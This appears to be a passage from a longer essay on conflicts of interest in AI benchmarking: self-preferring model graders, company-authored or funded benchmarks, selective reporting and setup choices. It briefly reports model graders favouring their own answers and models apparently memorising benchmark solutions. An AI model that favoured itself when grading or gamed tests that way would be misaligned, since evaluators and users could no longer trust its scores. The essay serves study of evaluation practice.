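Companies use model graders because human graders are slow and expensive. A model grader may score each answer or choose the better of two. Self-preference is a grader's tendency to rate its own answers higher than they deserve. A grader that usually chooses its own answers does not necessarily have this bias, because its answers may be better.

Suppose models A and B answer 100 maths questions, and exactly one of them is right on each question. A is right on 60 and B on 40. Two graders then choose the better answer in each pair without seeing which model wrote it. One grader is A itself, and the other is C, a model from a different company.

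| | A's answer chosen when A was right (60 questions) | A's answer chosen when B was right (40 questions) | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A as grader | 57 | 16 | 73 |
| C as grader | 54 | 8 | 62 |

A chose its own answer 73 times, and 57 of those choices were correct. The other 16 are suspicious because A preferred its own wrong answer to B's right one. C made the same mistake in A's favor only 8 times.

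Even these 16 choices may not be favouritism. A got those 40 questions wrong, so it may accept the same mistakes from any model. To check, an experimenter can replace A's wrong answers with another model's answers that contain the same mistakes. If A still prefers the wrong answer 14 times, nearly all of the 16 errors come from its inability to do the maths. If the number falls to 8, half of the errors depend on who wrote the answer. Both faults inflate A's score when A is the grader, so both matter to a buyer comparing products.

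For the many questions that have no checkable answer, researchers have to use human judgments as the standard, as Zheng, Chiang and colleagues did in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people gave them, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. GPT-4 and Claude-v1 also favoured some other models, and the researchers concluded that they had too little data to establish self-preference.

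Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) looked for a cause of models' preference for their own writing in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of people and other models with 73.5% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing, the models favoured it more as they got better at recognising it. This suggests that removing the author's name is a weak safeguard, because a grader may recognise the style.

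A grader may also favour its own answers without recognising them, because it finds them predictable. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) found that graders gave higher marks than people did to text the grader found predictable, whether or not it had written it. A model's own answers are usually predictable to it. If this is the main cause, a grader may also favour models with similar training, and a company would not avoid the problem by using one of its models to grade another.

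The best evidence that much self-preference is justified comes from tasks with checkable answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics, factual questions and programming. Stronger models graded more accurately, and much of their preference for their own answers was correct. But they were also more likely than weaker models to prefer their own answers when those answers were wrong. Reasoning at length before choosing reduced this tendency. Companies have since replaced most of the models tested, so the paper's percentages would need retesting on current graders.

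When Anthropic introduced Bloom, it tested how far models favoured themselves in decisions where they were one of the options. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored as the least biased of the models tested, but the judge, Claude Opus 4.1, was also an Anthropic model. Anthropic had a respectable reason for choosing it. Of 11 candidate judges, Opus 4.1 agreed best with the scores Anthropic's staff had given 40 transcripts by hand, with a rank correlation of 0.86. It therefore put the transcripts in nearly the same order as the staff did, but it could still have been slightly lenient towards Claude models. Repeating the comparison with judges from other companies would show whether the ranking depended on the choice of judge.

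More surprisingly, Claude Sonnet 4 favoured itself less in the same experiments when it had more room to reason, mainly because it more often identified the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option.

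## Benchmarks written or funded by AI companies

A company that leaves the grading to people or to another firm's model can still influence the score through the choice of questions. AI companies wrote or paid for several of the best-known benchmarks of recent years.

### How an honest author can gain an advantage

Benchmark authors decide what ability to test, write or collect tasks, and prepare correct answers or marking criteria. They discard questions that are faulty or too easy, then test some models and publish the scores. An author that also makes a model can gain an advantage at each of these steps without cheating.

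An AI company's choice of benchmark tasks is likely to match what it trained its model to do. Suppose model X completes 80% of coding tasks and 50% of legal ones, while model Y completes 60% and 70%. On a benchmark that is 70% coding and 30% legal, X wins by 71% to 63%. If those shares are reversed, Y wins by 67% to 59%. A company that thinks coding is the most important use of AI will train its model hard on code and also put a lot of code in its benchmark, so the benchmark can favor its model even if the company chose the tasks without looking at any scores.

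The marking criteria can favour the house style of the company that wrote them. If a company's staff like a short summary before the details, they may train their model to write one and also reward it in the marking criteria. A rival's model could then lose marks for giving the same information in a different order.

A company that writes a benchmark also benefits from early access to it. The company can see where its own model fails and work on that general weakness before anyone else has seen the test, even without training on the questions.

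### Humanity's Last Exam

The effect of discarding easy questions from a benchmark depends on who finds them easy. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-written academic questions from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing services to AI developers. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Humanity's Last Exam* that when the test was built, leading models were already scoring over 90% on older tests such as MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The organisers therefore tried each submitted question on leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. Human experts then reviewed the remaining questions.

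Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, object that this filtering unfairly penalises the five models the organisers used for it. A small example shows how large the penalty can be. Three equally good models each answer 200 of 1,000 candidate questions correctly. The organisers test the questions only on model A and delete the 200 it got right. A reliably knew 150 of these. The other 50 came from a group of 100 questions that it answers correctly half the time, so it will get about 25 of the remaining 50 right on a second try. Model B shares A's origins and knows much the same things. It had answered 150 of the deleted questions correctly, so it keeps 50 correct answers. Model C has different origins and does equally well on the deleted and the remaining questions, so it keeps 160.

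| | Score on all 1,000 questions | Score on the remaining 800 |
|---|---|---|
| A (the filter) | 20% | 3% |
| B (related to A) | 20% | 6% |
| C (unrelated) | 20% | 20% |

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports experiments in which filtering language tests with one model lowered the ranking of other models built on the same base, usually by several places.

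A filter that uses several models spreads the penalty among them, but none of them can benefit from taking part. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proves this for benchmarks that keep a question when few enough models on a panel answer it correctly. Take a panel of four and a rule that keeps a question if fewer than two succeed. Model A's vote matters only when exactly one of the other three succeeds. If A then fails, the question stays and counts against it. If A succeeds, the question goes, and A loses a mark it would have earned. (The proof assumes that the benchmark scores the same answers that the models voted with.)

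The penalty may be too small to change a ranking. Li also examined MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU whose questions had been filtered with a panel of models, half of them from the Llama 2 line. Rankings changed mainly among models that scored little better than guessing and models descended from Llama 2. The study did not establish that any panel model switched places with an unrelated one.

Phan and colleagues took the low scores on Humanity's Last Exam as a sign of a wide gap between AI models and human experts. The exam's question filter created part of that gap by removing questions the models could answer. It also exaggerates later progress, because even a new model no better than the old ones would appear to improve on them. But the organisers wanted a test that later models would not master quickly. The filter also distorts comparisons between two unrelated newer models much less.

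The same arithmetic applies when a company filters its own benchmark. Its models are at a disadvantage if they are the only ones used as the filter, and at an advantage if only rivals' models are used. In the second case, the company can still truthfully advertise a test that leading models find hard.

### GDPval and HealthBench

OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) introduced GDPval to track how the company's own models and others perform on economically valuable work. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. According to *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. OpenAI chose the occupations largely by rule, which gives an author less room to pick favourable tasks. It took the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US economic output and, within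 each, the mainly digital occupations with the largest total wages.

For the launch results, experts compared unlabelled work from seven models with a professional's work on 220 of the tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. The experts rated 47.6% of Claude's work as good as or better than the professional's. Patwardhan and colleagues described this share as "just over half" of the tasks in the first version of the paper and later corrected it to "just under half". In later results, several models passed 50%, and the best reached about 74%.

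OpenAI could easily have used a plain-text version of its test, which would have been simpler to run and would probably have put GPT-5 ahead of Claude. GPT-5 did better on plain text, although those tasks also came from a different mix of occupations, while Claude did better on PDFs, spreadsheets and presentations. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) points out that PDFs, Excel files and other non-text formats made up over 80% of the work, and suggests that graders may have rewarded neat layout.

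The grading was not completely blind. Patwardhan and colleagues warn that experts could sometimes have guessed which company's model had done the work, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally named itself.

GDPval also compares AI models with people, and OpenAI gains from a good result in that comparison whichever model comes first. The tasks come with full instructions, and the model gets one attempt with no conversation. OpenAI left out work that depends on unwritten knowledge, specialised commercial software or talking to other people. These exclusions make the test practical, but they also remove much of what makes a professional hard to replace. The estimates of time and money saved are based only on OpenAI's models, because the researchers could not obtain comparable figures for the others.

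For HealthBench, a medical test published in May 2025, OpenAI similarly recruited 262 physicians to write criteria for judging replies to 5,000 health conversations. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then judged whether each reply met them. OpenAI's o3 scored highest at launch with 60%, followed by xAI's Grok 3 with 54% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with 52%. The criteria are less likely to simply describe what o3 already did well because physicians wrote them. But OpenAI hired the physicians, designed the test and supplied the grader, so the result leaves more room for an author's advantage than GDPval's does.

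### SWE-bench Verified

In 2024 OpenAI edited SWE-bench, a benchmark that academic researchers had released in 2023. SWE-bench gives a model a bug report from an open-source project and runs hidden tests on the model's fix. Some tasks were almost impossible. For example, one test passed only if the fix produced a warning message whose exact wording was not in the task description.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench. Three people rated each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a serious problem, which removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators then chose 500 of the remainder. The best score for OpenAI's GPT-4o was 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one.

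OpenAI had thus thrown out two-thirds of the tasks it reviewed and doubled its own score. It had a good defence, because the developers rated the task descriptions and the tests, not the models' answers, and the faults had lowered the scores of every company's models. Scores also rose within individual levels of difficulty, so OpenAI had not simply kept the easy tasks. The company had a safety reason for the change too. It used SWE-bench to check whether its models were becoming dangerously autonomous, and a test that understated their abilities could hide a risk.

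OpenAI abandoned the benchmark on 23 February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks, out of 500, that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of those audited. In 35.5%, the tests required details of the solution that the task had not specified. In 18.8%, they checked for features that were not part of the task, and 5.1% had other problems.

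That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could solve those honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best model had already reached 80.9%. Some models also appeared to have memorized answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, and all three reproduced official solutions or details of task descriptions. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

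OpenAI gave up the test when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 held the record, at 80.9%, which is a reason for suspicion. But the evidence also counted against OpenAI's own model, and OpenAI published examples that others could examine. It recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and then audited that test too. This makes it seem less likely that OpenAI was just looking for a test that favored its models.

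OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken and withdraws OpenAI's recommendation of the benchmark. Human reviewers judged 249 of the 731 public tasks faulty, and a review by AI agents, with a final check by a researcher, found 200. Some faults made the benchmark easier. In 9.4% of tasks, the human reviewers' main complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass.

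### Vendors that disclose a conflict

Smaller companies write benchmarks too. IBIB, a ranking of business AI systems, comes from Iterate.ai, which sells such systems. *IB²* (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026) leaves the company's products out of the ranking but says that this does not remove the conflict of interest. Iterate.ai had built the 128 tasks to check its own systems before release, so the tasks may still suit products that resemble those systems.

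The benchmark's requirement that answers be strictly machine-readable, with no surrounding text, affected the ranking. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that the researchers paired with a sister model for images, wrapped 23 valid answers in ordinary prose, which counted as failures. The pair came last with 41.10 points out of 100. Stenstrom and colleagues had set the rule in advance, but they concede that more forgiving software would have recovered most of those answers. A customer with such software can expect GLM-5.2 to perform better than it did in the benchmark.

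The researchers are also cautious about the top of the ranking and treat the first nine systems as one group. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.34 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87.37, a gap small enough to disappear with a different selection of similar tasks.

Since the tasks remain secret, readers have to take much of this on trust. *SlopBench* (2026), a test of repetitive AI writing, is easier to check. Its three authors work for Slashy, which makes an AI email program and buys models from the kind of companies the benchmark ranks. Email also has the most scenarios of any part of the benchmark. *SlopBench* discloses both interests, and its prompts, the models' answers and the scoring code are public, so a company that disputes its rank can recalculate it. Its authors chose the weights themselves and did not register the study in advance, but critics can test other weights on the published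 data. IBIB reports each system's score on every group of tasks, so critics can test other weights there too, but outsiders cannot check the answers behind those scores.

### FrontierMath

A company can also pay for a benchmark and let someone else write it. In November 2024, the research institute Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of unpublished and extremely hard mathematics problems. The following month, OpenAI said that its o3 model had solved over 25% of them, far more than any earlier model. Epoch did not publicly disclose that OpenAI had supported the benchmark until around that time.

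Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the statements and solutions, except for 50 problems that Epoch was still preparing, for which OpenAI would receive only the statements. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to share the problems or reveal who had paid. Epoch had been free to tell the contributing mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor, but many of them did not know. Epoch said it should have been more open, and promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part and to disclose sponsorship publicly.

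The promise not to train on the problems was only verbal, according to Epoch's reply to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said he believed OpenAI's figure was accurate. But in remarks quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, he added that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the problems it was holding back.

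Having the answers made it possible for OpenAI to cheat and impossible for outsiders to rule it out, but it does not show that the company did so. OpenAI has said it did not use the problems to guide o3's development. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) goes too far in claiming that behaviour like OpenAI's "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation".

In April 2025 Epoch tested OpenAI's public release of o3, which solved about 10% of the problems. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a better test setup, and noted that OpenAI had tested on 180 problems and Epoch on a different set of 290. OpenAI staff said they had adapted the released model for speed and everyday use, so it differed from the one they had tested in December.

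If the larger set of problems included the original 180, its size cannot explain the whole gap. A model that solved 25% of the original problems, or 45, and none of the additional ones would still have scored about 16%. In that case, the rest of the gap must come from a difference in the model, the amount of computing power it used or its setup. OpenAI's December chart had shown a lower score, close to Epoch's, beneath the headline figure.

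Cheating is a poor explanation for the gap. If OpenAI had trained the released model on the answers, that model should have done well when Epoch tested it on many of the same problems. The low score does not rule out cheating with the December version, which nobody outside OpenAI can now test. Either way, customers could not get the advertised performance from the product they received.

After the controversy, OpenAI still had exclusive access to part of FrontierMath, according to a January 2026 note by Our World in Data, a research publication that charts the benchmark's scores. Epoch also revised some problems that year after an internal review found errors, according to *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026). Keeping problems secret stops models from learning the answers, but it also means few people can find such mistakes.

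### The case for company authors

Good tests are expensive. For GDPval's launch results, OpenAI ran seven models three times on each of 220 tasks, and three experts graded every attempt, for a total of 13,860 comparisons. At over an hour each, these would take one person about seven years of full-time work, though experts may have saved some time by ranking several pieces of work together. Few universities could pay for that much work. Epoch approached several other funders before agreeing terms with OpenAI.

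Companies also have technical expertise. OpenAI found many faulty SWE-bench tasks because it could run strong models on them repeatedly and pay engineers to study the failures. It gave FrontierMath technical help as well as money.

AI companies know how customers use their products, but they may put little of this knowledge into their published tests. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks. Those working in industry said their companies made decisions using internal tests, user logs and feedback, not published benchmarks. One thought companies often publish safety benchmarks as "part of PR campaign". Five interviews are too few to show how common this is, but they suggest that a company's knowledge of real use is a good reason to trust its benchmark only if the company has used that knowledge to build it.

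Branford and Kraft make a broader objection, which would apply even if every company scored its rivals fairly. A successful benchmark steers the whole field's work, and the labs that can afford to write one are already the most powerful. GDPval, for example, directs attention to office work that a model can finish alone.

### Whether authors win their own tests

OpenAI's models have both won and lost on benchmarks that the company wrote or funded. They led on HealthBench, and o3 set the record on FrontierMath, which OpenAI had funded. But Anthropic's Claude beat GPT-5 on GDPval at launch, and Anthropic later overtook OpenAI on SWE-bench Verified. These results are weak evidence of whether writing or funding a test gives a company an advantage. o3 was among the best models of its time and could have won a neutral test, while GPT-5 might have trailed Claude by more on a test that someone else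 had written. A company can also decline to publish a benchmark on which its model does badly. OpenAI published GDPval even though Claude beat its model, but nobody outside the company knows how many other tests it has withheld.

Benchmarks that several companies' models helped to write allow a more direct comparison, because each model answers questions from its own family and from others. *SemVerBench* (2026), which tests how well models understand software version rules, includes 60 questions from each of three model families. No model did significantly better on its own family's questions, and Google's Gemini did worse, scoring 70% on them and 84% on questions from the other two families. With so few questions, though, the test could easily miss a modest advantage. Even GPT-4.1's lead of 10 percentage points on its own family's questions was not statistically significant.

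*DynamicMCPBench* (2026), which tests how well models use software tools, found that models scored on average only half a percentage point higher on tasks written by their own model family, but results varied widely. GPT-5.4 mini scored 28 points higher on its own family's tasks, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 18.5 points lower. Some of these gaps may arise because one family wrote easier tasks than another. GLM-5.1, which ranked near the top, completed 71.9% of its own family's tasks and 46.4% of the rest. The lower score would put it level with the third-placed model instead of clearly ahead.

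## Choosing which tests, runs and setups to report

A company can gain from benchmarks it didn't write by running its model on many of them and publicising the ones where it did best. Suppose model A beats model B by three points on ten benchmarks and loses by three points on ten others. If each company publishes only the ten results where its model won, both announcements will show a three-point lead on every test. All the published scores are correct, but the average gap across the 20 benchmarks is zero.

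### The benchmarks companies highlight

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, catalogued the 231 benchmarks that 11 major AI developers highlighted across 139 model releases in 2025. Developers often describe the same benchmark as testing different abilities, so the researchers classified each one by what its creators said it measured.

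Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% (146) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% (89) in only one release. A few were widely used, such as GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. For most of the others, readers could not use the announcements to compare different companies' models.

Baack and colleagues argue that highlighted benchmarks serve market positioning more than scientific evaluation. Their counts are good evidence that the results are hard to compare, but weaker evidence that market positioning is the reason. A company that makes video models has no reason to report a coding test, and a benchmark published in November could appear in only a few releases that year. To show that a company picked its best results, a critic would need to know which other tests it ran.

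Readers usually can't tell whether a developer ran a test that it didn't report. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that two Indian models, Param2 and Krutrim-2, have no published score on GPQA Diamond. Their developers may never have run the test, or they may have run it and not published the result. Medicine has the same problem with drug trials whose results are never published.

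### What developers and outsiders report

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the 49,865 combinations of a model and a benchmark. Most of those lone reports seem to come from outsiders such as leaderboards. Results from the developer alone were most common on agentic benchmarks, where a model carries out a task over many steps, and made up 15.1% there. On safety benchmarks they made up 0.8%.

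In 94 of 181 cases (52%) where several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold the researchers had set. This doesn't show that developers inflate their scores, because the figure doesn't show whose scores were higher. The threshold also doesn't account for chance. If a model has an even chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, two runs will often differ by 7 percentage points by chance alone.

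Readers can rarely find out why two scores differ. Reuel and colleagues looked for basic settings, such as the maximum length of an answer and the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. At least one was missing for 96.5% of results. For agentic benchmarks, the records never gave the limits on the model's work. On 180 combinations that both the developer and an outsider had reported, developers' records contained none of the basic settings, and outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them on average. The collection process may have missed some settings that developers published elsewhere. But outsiders' records also lacked most of the settings, so developers' conflict of interest doesn't fully explain the lack of detail.

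### Testing many variants and publishing one

Companies can also select among versions of a model. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by LMArena, shows users answers to their question from two anonymous models and asks which is better. It turns the votes into ratings using a statistical method that accounts for the strength of each model's opponents. On the usual rating scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time.

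*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had tested many unreleased model variants on the Arena under false names and published only the score of the one they chose. By sampling votes from January to March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta's total rose to 43 when they included the Arena's separate leaderboard for images. They found no private variants from academic laboratories.

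Eight of the 13 researchers worked for Cohere or its research arm, and Cohere's models compete on the Arena. They disclosed this and said they began the study after noticing that the Arena was showing one of their models less often than commercial rivals.

Testing many variants raises the best score even if all of them are equally good. Each variant's measured rating is its true rating plus an error that depends on who happened to vote and what they asked. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Let Φ(z) be the probability that one rating comes out less than z standard deviations above the truth. The probability that all N ratings do so is Φ(z) multiplied by itself N times. The best rating is equally likely to fall above or below the level where that probability is one half:

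Φ(z)^N = 1/2, so Φ(z) = (1/2)^(1/N)

For 10 variants, the right-hand side is 0.933, and a table of the normal distribution gives z = 1.50. For 27 variants, it is 0.975, and z = 1.95. These z values are medians. The average best rating is slightly higher, at 1.54 standard deviations above the truth for 10 variants and 2.00 for 27.

Converting this into rating points requires knowing the standard deviation. To measure the effect of chance, Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model on the Arena twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points. If those are the usual 95% margins, the standard deviation was about 11 points. The standard deviation shrinks with more votes, and is about 6 points for a model that wins half of 3,000 votes.

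| Equally good variants tested | Average best rating, in standard deviations above the truth | Points gained if the standard deviation is 11 | Points gained with 3,000 votes per variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

A gain of 22 points is useful when models have close scores. Four other models ranked between the two identical entries, which were only 17 points apart.

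### The dispute over the size of the gain

Singh and colleagues give much larger figures from a simulation. In their summary of findings, they say that testing 10 variants raises the best score by about 100 points, but in their main text they give about 50 points for 20 variants. These figures can't both describe the same simulation, because testing more variants should increase the gain. A 100-point gain from 10 variants would require a standard deviation of 65 points, about six times the one in Cohere's test.

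LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the researchers chose the spread in their simulation arbitrarily. It puts the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. LMArena is right that the gain from luck alone is far below 100 points. It also correctly points out that the two identical entries had overlapping margins of error, so the difference between their scores could be due to chance. This doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes the better of two chance results still gains from it.

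Variants usually differ in quality too. The researchers also entered two versions of a larger Cohere model, each of which did better on different internal tests. The versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time. LMArena argues that helping a company find its best model is good, and that any substantial gain must come from a better model.

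The more the variants differ in true quality, the larger the share of the gain that is real. Suppose the true ratings of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 8 points and the voting adds random errors with a standard deviation of 6. The measured ratings then have a standard deviation of √(8² + 6²), or 10 points, and the highest will be about 20 points above average. On average, 64% (8²/10²) of that lead reflects real quality, so if the company tested the winner again with new voters, its lead would shrink to about 13 points.

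Even the 13 points could mislead, because they show that Arena users prefer this variant, which may be no better at other work. A rival that entered only one version had no chance to find out which of its own variants users liked most. LMArena says that any developer could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed, under a policy it had published in March 2024, and that larger companies submit more because they build more models. That may be so, but the ranking still partly measured how many variants each company had submitted.

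LMArena also argues that the bonus from luck shrinks because new users keep voting after a model's release. If a variant enters the leaderboard with 3,000 votes and an 11-point bonus from luck, another 9,000 votes will reduce the bonus to about 3 points. But by then the company may already have advertised the model's position at launch.

LMArena replied that it would mark a score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in after release, but only if the company had tested more than 10 models in parallel. A company that tested exactly 10 equally good variants would avoid the label, and with 2,000 votes each, the highest-scoring variant would still gain about 12 points from luck. Singh and colleagues wanted stricter rules, including a public limit on private variants (such as three at a time) and permanent publication of every variant's score.

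Selection works the same way on a benchmark with fixed questions. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each of 200 questions correctly. Its average score is 50%, but the best of ten runs will typically be about 55%.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the choice of setup

A company can get a larger gain by changing the test setup. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that a model must work out without instructions. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the score came from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes figures from ARC Prize, which runs the test, showing that the same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

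OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how a setup can make so much difference. After every move, the standard software discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only its past moves and some brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. When the record passed 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest parts.

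OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the reasoning between moves and replaced the deletion with compaction, in which the model summarises a long record and continues from the summary. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize later ran a similar comparison itself, on games it doesn't release to the public. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it gives results for GPT-6 Astra, the version before 6.2, at six levels of reasoning effort.

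| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Approximate cost | Adapted setup | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,000 | 98.6% | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,000 | 98.4% | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | $41,000 | 99.9% | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,000 | 98.4% | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,000 | 98.0% | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | $50,000 | 96.7% | $23,000 |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced the 99.9% in its opening paragraph without naming the setup there. That figure was the best of six, but the average on the adapted setup was 98.3%, so choosing the best made little difference. The choice of setup mattered far more. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that ARC Prize published both scores on launch day, so a reader who looked beyond OpenAI's announcement could find the lower one.

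OpenAI has a good case for the adapted setup. Its products already retain reasoning and compact long records, so a test without those features understates what customers will get. The features are also general, not tools for solving these puzzles. ARC Prize separately tested Astra in a setup where it could write and run its own code, and treated that result as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

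The case for the standard setup is that people also use the benchmark to compare models. ARC Prize responded to OpenAI's July results by saying a common approach without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. If each company used its own software, a higher score might reflect better memory management rather than a better model.

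Mixing setups also distorts apparent progress over time. GPT-5.6 Sol's official score was 7.8%. Comparing that with GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% suggests a gain of 92 percentage points, but the gain on the standard setup was 55 points.

The setup can even decide which model scores higher. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), which put it almost nine percentage points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 97.72% for Fable, presumably on an adapted setup, and 100% for Astra, so Anthropic and OpenAI could each truthfully claim to have the better model by choosing which setup to report.

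A common setup isn't necessarily neutral. If it leaves out a feature that one company's models depend on, it favours companies whose models don't need it. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, similarly treats standardised settings as the evaluator's choices and not necessarily the only correct way to run a test.

Which score to use therefore depends on the question. A customer choosing a product needs the score from the setup that the product uses. A researcher measuring how much the models themselves have improved needs scores from a common setup, and should check that it doesn't handicap some of the models. ARC Prize has decided to publish both scores with clear labels, which serves both readers. The scores would mislead them only if a company quoted one without its label.

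### What a report should state

Readers can allow for selection if the report tells them what there was to select from.

| What to state | What readers can then check |
|---|---|
| Every test run, including those left out of the announcement | Whether the model's lead holds across all of them |
| The number of variants tested, the spread of their scores and how the company chose one | How much of the winning score could be luck |
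| The setup, including prompts, tools, memory, reasoning effort and limits | Whether two scores are comparable |
| The number of attempts, and whether the score is the average or the best | Whether the user can expect the same result from a single attempt |
| The cost of the run | Whether the user could afford that performance |

A company that doesn't want to reveal unfinished products by publishing every variant's score could publish only the number of variants and the spread of their scores. It could also retest the chosen variant on new questions and report only that result, which would remove the gain from luck on the original test.

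Reporting everything can also make it harder for readers to find the few scores that matter among hundreds. The company can still highlight a handful in its announcement, provided it links to the full list and explains why it chose them.

It is harder to know whether the list is complete. An outside organisation that runs the tests has its own record. LMArena, for example, knows how many variants each company submitted and could publish that number beside the rating. Outsiders have no such record when a company tests its model privately, but the company could publish its list of tests before running them, so that readers would notice if a result never appeared. Reuel and colleagues' records of 635 benchmarks include a field for a link to such a plan, and it was empty for all of them.

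## Should a result count for less because of who made the tool?

A reader who can't get a complete list of a company's tests still has to decide how far to trust the score it published. The case for trusting it less than an outsider's score has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Every evaluation tool contains choices that competent people would make differently.
2. Those choices can change the result.
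3. People with a stake in the result tend to choose in their own favour, whether or not they realise it.
4. Readers usually can't see what the result would have been under other choices.
5. So a good result from an interested party's tool is weaker evidence than the same result from a tool that no interested party has shaped.

The sepsis research supports the first two premises well. Kamran and colleagues, for example, lowered one model's AUROC from 0.87 to 0.47 on the same patients by changing only which scores counted. The third premise is about how people behave, so it needs a different kind of evidence. Most objections target the third or fourth premise.

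### How choice weakens a result

A pass is evidence that a product is good only to the extent that good products pass more often than bad ones. Suppose half of all products are good, and that on any reasonable tool a good product has an 80% chance of passing and a bad one a 20% chance. If an outsider picks the tool, a buyer who sees a pass can be 80% confident that the product is good.

Now suppose the maker tries five such tools and publishes a pass if it gets one. Almost every good product passes at least one. If the results are independent, 67% of bad products do too, because the chance of failing all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A published pass now justifies only 60% confidence that the product is good (100 out of 167). In practice, a product that fails one tool is more likely to fail the next, so the drop in confidence would be smaller.

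The pass still raises the buyer's confidence above the initial 50%. By the same arithmetic, a poor result is more convincing when the maker was free to choose the tool, as when OpenAI reported that a rival's model came first on GDPval.

### Judging a claim by its source

Philosophers call rejecting a claim because of where it came from the genetic fallacy. The strength of Northpointe's argument that officials need to know the PPV depends on its reasoning, so it would be a mistake to dismiss the argument because Northpointe sold the product.

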